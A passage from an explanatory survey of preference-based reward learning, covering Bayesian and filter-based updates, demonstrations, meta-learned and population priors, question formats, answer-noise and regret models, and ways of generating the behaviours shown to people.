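2. A matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which the parameters moved during training. The program stores 200 such directions in a matrix A. With θ\* as the final snapshot, it considers only networks of the form

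   θ = θ\* + A z

   where z is a list of 200 numbers. The thousands of other directions stay fixed.

3. The belief about z starts as a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ = 0 and a variance of 0.07 in every direction. A covariance matrix Σ records the variances and how the 200 numbers vary together.

4. To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full network and picks the pair of clips with the highest information gain under those networks.

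5. The program computes p, the chance that the person will prefer clip A according to the current mean, and then the sensitivity H of that chance to changes in z:

   H = p(1 − p) × (gradient of A's reward − gradient of B's reward)

   This is the "extended" part of the filter. It replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight line at the current estimate.

6. With y = 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, the update is

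   K = Σ Hᵀ / (H Σ Hᵀ + V)

   μ ← μ + K (y − p)

   Σ ← Σ − K H Σ

V is the assumed noise in the answers, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07. The gain K controls how far the answer moves the estimate. After the update, the program can discard the answer, because μ and Σ already contain its effect.

For example, suppose that in one dimension the variance is 0.07 and the difference between the gradients is 4. If the program gives both clips an equal chance of being preferred, p is 0.5 and H is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The gain is then 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5. When the person picks A, the estimate moves by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the variance halves to 0.035. If p was 0.95 before the person picked A, the estimate moves by less than 0.01.

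If the person picks B when p was 0.95, the estimate moves back by about 0.17, which is less than after a coin-flip question, even though the answer was far more surprising. Under this rule, an accidental answer changes the estimate little, but a confidently wrong estimate is slow to correct. In their experiments, Zhou and Biyik recompute the straight line five times per answer, which brings the update closer to the true curve.

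The tests of PreferenceEKF covered 12 simulated control tasks, including running, walking, twirling a pen and crossing a maze. After the warm-up, a scripted teacher answered 60 questions, about 5 to 15% of them wrongly. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF predicted unseen answers better than an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation of the whole network. It did about as well as a slower method that samples only the network's last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family that includes Metropolis–Hastings. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, the ensemble roughly five times as long, the Laplace approximation 355 minutes and the sampling method 780 minutes.

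Some of PreferenceEKF's advantage over ensembles comes from having more samples. In a smaller test with five networks each, PreferenceEKF gave the correct answers an average probability of about 80%, against 60% for the ensemble. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.) With 100 networks each, the figures were 77% and 73%. A very large ensemble therefore comes close to PreferenceEKF, if the robot can keep retraining it.

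The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods scored similarly, close to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. PreferenceEKF also did about as well with random questions as with questions it chose (p = 0.077), so its advantage comes more from how it learns from answers than from which questions it asks.

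The method was designed to learn from one person but has not been properly tested that way. The only human answers in the experiments came from a crowd, and every method predicted them poorly. Zhou and Biyik blame the mixture of tastes, which one bell-shaped belief cannot represent. They also found the method sensitive to all its noise settings, including V and the starting variance, and tuned them by search. When the starting variance was too large and V was too small, predictions improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse. A robot with only 60 answers from one owner could set few of them aside for tuning.

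### Demonstrations first, questions after

The other way to reduce the number of questions is to start from a better belief about the reward, which the same person can often supply by demonstrating the task. A demonstration is in effect a choice among all the movements the person could have made, and choosing one route from 1,000 gives up to about 10 bits of information.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, build on this in DemPref, the combined method that Palan and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The person first demonstrates the task, and the robot sets its starting belief to

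b⁰(w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(demonstrations)) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the belief before any teaching, Φ is the sum of the features of all the demonstrations, and β measures how reliably the person demonstrates. If β = 0, the demonstrations don't change the belief. After the demonstrations, the robot asks comparison questions and multiplies the belief by the likelihood of each answer, as usual.

The formula scores only the demonstrated movement. A complete version would divide by the total score of all the movements the person could have made, which takes far more computation. Without that division, the belief shifts towards any feature with a high total in the demonstration, even if that total would have been high for every possible movement.

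Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come before questions. An unprompted demonstration provides the same information whether it comes before or after the questions, but the robot can choose better questions after a demonstration because it can target what remains unclear. This order therefore yields at least as much information as the reverse.

The argument holds fully for a single question but is weaker for a series, because the robot picks each question greedily, looking only one step ahead. The paper notes that greedy choice has no guarantee under information gain, so a sequence of questions chosen with less knowledge could occasionally turn out better. In simulations and in two user studies with a seven-joint Fetch arm, DemPref learned more efficiently than methods that used only one of the two sources.

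The larger assumption is that people's mistakes in demonstrating are random, when some are systematic. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drive, so more demonstrations of their own driving would strengthen the robot's belief in the wrong weights.

### Repairing what the demonstrations taught badly

A confident mistake takes many questions to correct. Suppose a teacher forgot about the person next to the laptop and left the robot believing that the weight on distance from that person is 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the true value is 0.5. The true value is five standard deviations away, so under this belief it is about 270,000 times less probable than zero. An answer that has a 73% chance under the true weight and a 27% chance under the wrong one improves that ratio by a factor of 2.7. The robot needs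 12 or 13 such answers before it considers the two values equally likely.

Merker and colleagues edit the belief before the questions start. The robot first summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. It then sorts the features into three groups. A test based on variance in the demonstrations finds relevant features that the teacher neglected. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges which features do not matter for the task, by majority vote over ten separate queries about each feature. The remaining features count as well taught. An invented example shows what happens to each group:

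| Weight on distance from | After the demonstrations | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop (taught well) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Person (taught badly) | 0.0 ± 0.1 | Every permitted value equally likely |
| Apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The more of the ten votes called the apple irrelevant, the more strongly its effect on the reward is pulled towards zero. Choosing the questions needs no special rule. The only large uncertainty left is about the person, so the pairs with the highest information gain are those that differ in distance from the person.

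Before asking its questions, the robot can also tell the user which features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the human, and ask the user to focus on them. The answer model then includes only those features in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Merker and colleagues tested the edited belief with a simulated person in two scenes, the coffee task and one with a utensil near a stove. They tried every choice of one or two neglected features out of four, which gave 20 combinations. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that the robot rated best. On average, the edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene.

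Two further comparisons show where the gain came from. Summarising the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution, without editing it, did worse than the standard method, so the summary itself did not help. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full edit, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features. The method depends on sorting the features correctly. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and its starting belief was worse.

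### Telling the person what to watch

The 12 participants in the user study answered questions with the edited belief, with the explanation, with both, and with neither. In each condition, the neglected feature was the laptop for one task and the person for the other. The edited belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), by about the same amount when used alone. Using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains.

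Explanations also made the questions easier to understand and answer, and lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not clearly prefer having the explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

The study tested the repair under favourable conditions. Instead of collecting demonstrations from the participants, the researchers used the same flawed ones from a simulated teacher for everybody, and they gave the robot the correct sorting of the features. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain would remain if the robot had to diagnose a real person's teaching.

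In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations eventually did harm: the learned reward improved quickly over the first few answers, then declined. A person who attends only to distance from the human gives the same kind of answer every time, and each answer pushes that weight higher. The weight vector's length cannot exceed 1, so the other weights must eventually shrink. If the weight for the human reaches 0.9, for example, the weight for the laptop can be at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, even if it correctly began at 0.6. Further answers cannot correct this, because the person is ignoring the laptop. With two neglected features, explanations did not cause this decline, but they didn't help much either.

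Yet real people still did better with explanations after ten questions about one neglected feature. The results may differ because the simulated person weighs all the features perfectly when given no instructions. An explanation therefore has no lapses in attention to correct and can only remove information. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction once the robot has learned the neglected feature, but they have not tested when to do so.

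### Starting from earlier tasks

If the owner has taught nothing yet, the robot can borrow from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh pre-train the reward network on tasks with known rewards, using a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. Ordinary training would look for parameters ψ that suit the earlier tasks on average. Meta-learning looks for parameters that suit each task *after* a small adjustment to it:

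minimise over ψ: Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

L is the error in predicting answers, Dᵢ contains the comparisons from task i, and α is the size of the adjustment. Pre-training produces a network that can be adjusted to many different rewards with only a few answers. On a new task, the robot asks some questions, adjusts the network, trains its policy for a while and asks again. Each time it adjusts the network, it starts from the pre-trained parameters and fits them to all the answers so far. Starting from the latest parameters instead gave worse results.

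The earlier tasks were ten simulated jobs for a robot arm, in 25 variations each. The network was trained on 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total, before the new task began. It then reached near-perfect success on most of six new tasks, using a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE. For tasks where PEBBLE had needed tens of thousands of answers, that is still more than a thousand.

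Pre-training the reward made it practical for a person to teach simpler tasks. Four users each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated two-joint arm to reach an unknown point, and all four got better results with the pre-trained reward than with PEBBLE. Performance declined only when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true goal. On harder tasks, one expert user found the questions easier to answer with pre-training, because the arm already tended to move towards objects and so the clips looked more distinct.

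### Starting from other people

Language-model personalisation applies the same idea to people. Training a reward model from scratch for each user would take thousands of answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume instead that everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same few components:

r_user(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

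This is the weighted sum from the coffee task again, with x as the prompt and y as the response, but here a neural network learns the features φ from the answers of many users. A new user only has to supply the weights λ.

To find the components, the program arranges past answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. If a few shared components explain most of the differences between people, they can reproduce most of the table. Singular value decomposition gives a first estimate of the components, and further training refines it. In one dataset, using more than six components brought little improvement.

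For a new user, the program asks about the pairs of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain under the current weights. Answers to 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as well as answers to more than 40 random ones. Twenty-eight volunteers then each made 15 comparisons to personalise the system. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The reward components came from language models playing users with invented tastes, such as a preference for long or short responses. It is encouraging that they worked for real people, but the test covered only tastes that those components could express.

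A method that shares components across users still needs a good starting belief about each newcomer. Shenfeld and colleagues start each newcomer's weights near zero, as if the newcomer had no preferences, although they could use earlier users' weights to estimate which preferences are common. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing factorisation methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and giving no measure of uncertainty.

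In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) base the starting belief on earlier users. Their system, CAPE, learns from those users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user directly about one criterion at a time, such as how much humour they want on a scale from 1 to 5, and uses each answer to update its predictions for all the criteria. In one example, a user who firmly rejects a conversational tone is next asked about formal definitions, while a user who welcomes it is asked about humour.

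On medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems, CAPE's responses after five questions achieved 80.8% of the improvement that knowing the user's complete profile would have brought. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions achieved 68.5%. On the mathematics problems, that model had learned to ask every user the same questions.

Giving everyone the average user's preferences, without asking any questions, achieved 75.5% overall and between 72% and 82% depending on the subject. The five questions therefore added only about five percentage points, and choosing them adaptively rather than at random saved about one question. Most of the benefit came from knowing the population. All the users were simulated.

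### When the new person or task is unlike the earlier ones

A starting belief learned from other tasks can steer the robot away from a good solution. In one of Hejna and Sadigh's tests with a human user, the robot had to close a door. PEBBLE, which used no data from other tasks, made reasonable progress, probably because the arm can just slam into the door. The pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first, which suited the earlier tasks but was unnecessary here. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning the reward from scratch to work better than adapting the old one when a task is very different from the earlier ones.

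With shared components, a new person whose taste is an unusual mixture of them has to answer more questions, because the evidence must outweigh the starting belief. If no component measures what the person cares about, more answers do not help, just as they do not help when a feature is missing.

A system that predicts a user's preferences from other people's may not ask about the ones it gets wrong. Suppose 95% of earlier users who disliked a conversational tone wanted formal definitions, but a new user dislikes both. The system assigns a high probability to the user wanting formal definitions, so asking about them has a low expected information gain, and it will probably use its five questions on other criteria. The user then receives formal definitions without having had a chance to refuse them. CAPE's tests give little evidence about people with unusual preferences, because Bose and colleagues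 removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about.

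## Choosing the kind of question and modelling the answer

So far the robot has mostly asked which of two behaviours is better. It could also ask the owner to rank several behaviours, give a score, or say in words what should change. Each kind of answer needs its own answer model.

### What each kind of answer can tell

The number of possible answers limits how much one answer can tell. With n possible answers, the limit is log₂ n bits.

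| Question | Behaviours to watch | Most it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 4.6 bits |
| Slider with 11 positions | 2 | 3.5 bits |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 3.3 bits |

Real answers carry less information because people make mistakes. If the robot has no idea which of two behaviours the owner prefers, and the owner picks correctly 73% of the time, the answer carries about 0.16 bits. At 95% it carries 0.71 bits. A simple question that people answer reliably can therefore give more information than a richer one that they answer badly.

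Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to a choice among several behaviours: the probability of choosing one is its exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all the behaviours shown. A ranking of four behaviours is then a series of such choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. A ranking gives more information per behaviour watched than a single choice, but its last step compares the two behaviours the owner likes least, and the owner may not care which of them ranks higher.

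A slider records how strongly the person prefers one behaviour over another. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the person answers with a number from −1 to 1, where each end means a strong preference for one of the two behaviours and 0 means no preference. Two owners who both choose the wide route past the laptop would give the same answer to a plain comparison, even if one barely cares and the other would wait a minute to keep the cup away from the laptop. The slider distinguishes them if each uses it consistently.

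The robot can also ask the owner about features directly, for example whether clearance matters more than speed. This works only if the owner understands the features, and a ranking does not show how many extra seconds a centimetre of clearance is worth. Ranking can still help people prepare for comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features, described in plain language, before one set of comparisons so that their later answers would be more consistent.

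### Scores, comparisons and the length of a clip

To score clips consistently, the owner has to remember what a 7 meant ten clips ago. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) warns that such a scale shifts over time and biases the answers. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots.

They also tested scores without the problem of human memory. A program reported the exact total reward of each clip, and a network learned to predict these totals. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, although the totals contained more information. This was probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to fit. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Scores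 did work for Daniel and colleagues' grasping robot, where a single expert gave every score.

Clip length also matters. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues needed far more comparisons to get the same result from single frames as from clips. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening, while beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. They chose the shortest length at which this proportion held, which was one to two seconds. In the game Q\*bert, the agent never learned to pass the first level from human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

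How the robot presents the clips can also change the answer. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points to two biases. When clips appear one after the other, the first can anchor how people judge the second. People also tend to remember the end of an experience and its most intense moments (the peak-end rule). Showing short clips side by side removes the effect of order, but a dramatic last half-second can still outweigh the rest of a clip.

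### Corrections

An owner who grabs the robot's arm as the cup nears the laptop also reveals a preference, even though the robot didn't ask a question. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns such corrections into comparisons between moments. Its simpler version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so every earlier moment counts as better than every later one. Because the robot may have been doing well at first, a second version assumes that the behaviour improved up to some unknown peak and then declined. The program alternates between estimating where the peak was and refitting its measure of value to the resulting comparisons, until neither changes.

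If the robot recorded 40 moments before the correction, they form 780 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the recording's length, so the method trains on a random subset. All 780 pairs come from a single human decision, so treating them as independent answers would make the robot far too confident. The time of the correction is also only a rough signal, because an owner who is looking elsewhere will step in late.

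### Comparisons in words

The owner can use a sentence to say what to change and in which direction. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people watched one movement at a time and typed a comparison such as "move farther from the stove".

The system first has to learn what sentences such as "farther from the stove" mean. For a kitchen task, the researchers collected 321 movements of a real robot arm and 496 sentences, and matched the sentences to differences between pairs of movements. One network turns each movement into a vector (a list of numbers), and a language model does the same for each sentence. Training makes the sentence's vector point in the same direction as the difference between the two movements' vectors. The robot can then add the vector for "farther from the stove" to that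 of the movement it has just shown. The sum represents an imaginary movement that is similar but stays farther from the stove.

Each sentence gives the robot two kinds of comparison. First, the owner prefers the imaginary movement to the one shown. Second, the owner chose to mention the stove rather than speed, so they probably value this change more than the others, and the robot treats the imaginary movement as better than versions changed in those other ways. Both kinds go into the Bradley–Terry model, and in simulation they worked better together than separately.

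Ten people then taught the arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each gave 20 comparisons in one session and 20 sentences in the other, and half started with comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the movement that scored highest under the reward function learned so far. They gave higher ratings over the session when they taught with sentences (p < 0.05).

| | Sentences | Comparisons |
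|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The average survey score was 23.9% higher for sentences than for comparisons. Answering with a sentence also took 11.3% less time, even including typing, because people had only one movement to watch. But the comparisons used random pairs, some of them nearly equal and hard to judge. Better-chosen pairs might have narrowed the gap.

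The same ten people had earlier used sentences to improve a movement step by step, without a learned reward. They rated the experience well, but the number of steps they needed fell into two clusters. In simulation, this procedure could cycle among good movements without reaching the best one, because it discarded each sentence after using it. A third study, also with ten people, compared sentences about chosen movements with sentences about random ones. Survey scores were 8.31% higher for chosen movements, but the ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly. With only 32 movements to choose from and 20 questions per session, the two methods often showed the same movements.

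The system works only with the kinds of object it was trained on, so the owner would have to rely on someone else to prepare it for a new kitchen. Hirota and colleagues also leave open how to interpret a vague remark such as "be careful around that stove", which gives neither a feature nor a direction.

### How far to trust an answer

The Bradley–Terry model often includes a number β that measures how reliably the person answers:

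P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

At β = 0 the person answers at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the behaviour with the higher reward. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight in the reward. If the robot fixes the length of the weight vector, as Merker and colleagues do, it has to set β separately or estimate it from the answers. It can also use a different β for different sources, such as a low one for clumsy demonstrations and a higher one for comparisons.

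Even a careful person sometimes presses the wrong button. Under the formula above, mistakes become vanishingly rare when one behaviour is much better, but Christiano and colleagues argue that people have a constant chance of error that never falls to zero. They therefore assume that 10% of answers are random:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (the formula above) + 0.1 × ½

Suppose two rewards are equally probable. Route A scores 1 point more than the alternative under the first reward and 1 point less under the second. The owner picks A. The robot then multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by the ratio of that answer's probabilities under the two rewards. At β = 1 this ratio is 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. At β = 3 it is 0.953/0.047, or 20. If 10% of answers are random, the two probabilities at β = 3 become 0.907 and 0.093, and the ratio drops to about 10.

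The next table assumes that the first reward is the true one, so picking B is a mistake.

| Odds in favour of the true reward | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 3, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one correct answer | 2.7 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| After one mistaken answer | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| After three correct answers | 20 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 | 940 to 1 |
| After three correct and one mistaken | 7.4 to 1 | 400 to 1 | 96 to 1 |

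In every column, a wrong answer leaves the robot two answers behind where a correct one would have. The larger danger is setting β too high. If the owner is right only 73% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least two of the first three answers are wrong. In that event, a robot that assumes β = 3 would give odds of at least 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward, and might stop asking questions. If it assumed β = 1, two wrong answers out of three would lead to odds of only 2.7 to 1.

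The random share protects the robot most when a question looks easy. Suppose the two rewards predict leads of +3 and −3, and the owner chooses the wrong option by accident. At β = 3, the odds shift towards the wrong reward by a factor of 8,100. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, they shift by a factor of 19, which is the most that any single answer can shift them. If the following questions are closer, with predicted leads of +0.3 and −0.3, the robot needs ten correct answers to undo the mistake without the random share, and four with it. However, the random share also makes correct answers count for less.

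Christiano and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how reliable people's answers are. On the simulated robots, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as error-free answers from a program. On most of the Atari games, human answers often worked about as well as a set of error-free answers that was 40% smaller. Several contractors sometimes answered for the same agent, and their disagreements introduced errors that a single owner would avoid.

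### When two behaviours look about equal

A forced choice between two nearly equal routes produces an answer close to a coin toss. Bıyık and colleagues add the option "About Equal" and a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The three probabilities always add up to one, and at δ = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With δ = 1, the value they used in their experiments, it predicts:

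| Lead of A | Picks A | About equal | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

When A leads by 1, a person forced to choose would pick B 27% of the time, so adding the "about equal" option cuts the mistakes by more than half. An "about equal" answer is also evidence against any reward that predicts a large gap, because it is 4.6 times as likely if the routes are equal as if A leads by 3. But it cannot separate the two rewards in the earlier example, because it is equally likely whether A or B leads by 1.

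In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the "about equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so some reduction was bound to occur. In the corresponding studies with real people, the researchers required participants to state a preference. A real owner might press "about equal" out of boredom, and the robot would treat that as evidence of a small gap. The value of δ also differs between people, but the robot can estimate it along with the reward.

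Christiano and colleagues handle ties more simply. If the person calls two clips equally good, the network learns to predict a 50% chance for each. They also let people say that they cannot compare the clips, and discard those answers. "I can't tell" may mean only that the video was unclear, so discarding the answer avoids a false conclusion, but it still uses up one of the owner's few questions.

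### What people judge when they watch a clip

All these formulas assume that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) disputes this with an example of two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

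Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it departs from the best course. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state s onwards. If chance plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

The chance of preferring clip A then depends on how much lower its regret is than the other clip's. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third option, the *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward during the clip plus the reward the person expects after it.

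Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every second until the cup reaches its goal, and the owner watches three two-second clips. In clip A, the cup starts 5 seconds from the goal and ends 3 seconds away. In clip B, it starts 5 seconds away, moves in the wrong direction and ends 7 seconds away. In clip C, it starts 2 seconds away and reaches the goal.

| | Summed reward | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
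|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Clip B | −2 | −9 | 4 |
| Clip C | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts indifference among all three. The regret and bootstrapped-return models both predict a 98% chance of preferring A to B, but their predictions differ for A and C. The regret model predicts indifference because neither contains a mistake, while the bootstrapped-return model predicts a preference for C because C ends in a better position.

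To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). This means the regret model gave the actual answers a geometric average probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for summed reward, so the difference is small and much of what people chose remains unexplained.

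The gap was clearer in the learned behaviour. When the researchers trained on small portions of the data (roughly 18 to 90 answers each), the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, though the difference was not statistically significant at the smallest size. With several hundred answers, both models did well. A result from Christiano and colleagues also suggests that people look ahead. In the racing game Enduro, human judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and an agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning on the game's own score.

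Summed reward has another weakness that more answers cannot fix. Adding 2 points per second to the robot's reward raises the totals of all two-second clips equally, so it changes no predicted answer. But the robot now gains a point for every second before the cup arrives, so its best plan is never to finish. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings from all their tasks. The regret model avoids the problem because the added reward changes which behaviour is best, and therefore which clips people should prefer. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to identify the best behaviour, while unlimited answers based on summed reward sometimes are not.

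### Objections to regret

Regret is harder to compute because each time the robot revises its reward, the best course of action changes, and V changes with it. Knox and colleagues approximate V from a set of policies prepared in advance, while contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by learning a policy directly.

It also makes the strong assumption that the person can recognise the best course on sight. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this requires knowing how actions change the world, and proposes an answer model between summed reward and regret that assumes less knowledge. Marklund and Van Roy show that the robot can infer the person's goals from their choices even if those choices are based on wrong expectations about the future.

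An owner's answers also depend on how capable they expect the robot to be. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people about an agent's capabilities changed their preferences. An owner who thinks the arm is clumsy might reject a path close to the laptop that they would accept from a skilled arm. As the robot improves, the owner's earlier answers could become misleading even if their taste stays the same.

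If people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the advantage of each action and treats that advantage as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. In the coffee example, the robot would learn that moving towards the goal is good in itself. This works while the desk stays the same, but the learned values depend on the best route around the laptop, so they go out of date when someone moves the laptop.

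Regret and summed reward predict the same answers when the two runs being compared start in the same state, reach an end and involve no chance. Either model therefore works for a robot arm that shows whole carries across the desk. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for this reason, but notes that an answer about a long run does not show which part of it was good. This drawback is greater for a neural network than for a robot with three known features. The two models also make largely the same predictions when a language model gives a single response. They differ for unfinished chains of reasoning, where *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for regret.

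### Changing the question to fit the model

A researcher can also help people answer in the way the preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the delivery game. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret made their answers follow the displayed quantity more closely, but calculating either quantity requires already having the reward function.

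Training people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. When the researchers switched to a different game, training in summed reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired people out. Even so, untrained people's answers in the new game were closer to regret than trained people's answers were to summed reward.

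The simplest change is to reword the question. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the summed-reward model, a small but statistically significant effect. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" also moved answers towards the regret model, but not significantly. With only nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Both wordings led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral question when the robot used the matching model.

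Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores good and bad luck.

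## Producing the behaviours to ask about

A robot can only ask about behaviours it has available. Suppose every carrying motion in its collection passes 30 cm from the laptop. Any two motions then get the same reward for distance, so no answer can reveal how much weight the person puts on distance. Choosing questions more cleverly cannot help, because no two motions in the collection differ in distance.

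### Pools of random movements

The simplest source of behaviours is a large pool of random movements. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) built a pool of 500,000 pairs for each of five tasks by making simulated robots take random actions from a fixed starting state. Few such movements achieve anything, but comparing two failures can still be informative. An owner who prefers a slow carry that stops short of its goal to a fast one that brushes the laptop gives some information about how they weigh time and distance. The pool has to cover a wide range of feature values, but it doesn't need to contain any successes.

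Random actions work less well when an important event is rare. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional game. Only about 10 of their first 500 random trajectories showed the agent eating an apple. When people could label moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model had almost no examples of "good", and the trained agent ate barely one apple per episode.

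### Composing a pair directly

The robot can also generate a new pair of behaviours for each question, as Sadigh and colleagues did in 2017. An optimiser adjusts the starting state and both sequences of actions to maximise the expected information from the answer. For an arm with seven joints that moves for 20 steps, this means choosing 2 × 7 × 20 = 280 numbers, plus the starting state.

The optimiser improves a first guess by small steps, so it can get stuck at a mediocre pair. In tests by Biyik and colleagues, direct optimisation performed poorly on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket. It took 36 to 146 seconds per question, and on a simulated seven-joint arm it produced no questions in a reasonable time. People in the user study by Palan and colleagues had already complained about how slow this approach was.

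A third option reduces the search to two guesses about the owner. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a method that looks for two probable sets of weights that disagree with each other. A planner then finds the best trajectory for each set. In the first example, the weights would be those of the careful owner and the hurried owner, and the planner would produce the wide route and the direct route.

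### Clips from the agent's own practice

An agent that learns by trial and error produces clips as it practises, without separate data collection. But each new policy is a small revision of the last, so the clips tend to look alike. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) call this policy bias in *DAPPER*. They worked with four-legged robots, where a person may be unable to say which of two similar gaits is better.

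They address this by training a new policy from scratch after every reward update and comparing it with earlier policies. A second network learns from the pairs that people could not judge and predicts whether they will be able to judge a new pair. The robot uses this prediction to choose which pairs to ask about and as part of the next policy's reward, where it has a weight of 0.6 and the learned preference has a weight of 0.4. This makes new policies easier to tell apart from old ones. In the experiments, only this method learned consistently as the pairs became harder to judge. However, it needs a fast simulator because, with the published settings, each new policy trains for about 4.9 million steps before the person answers ten questions.

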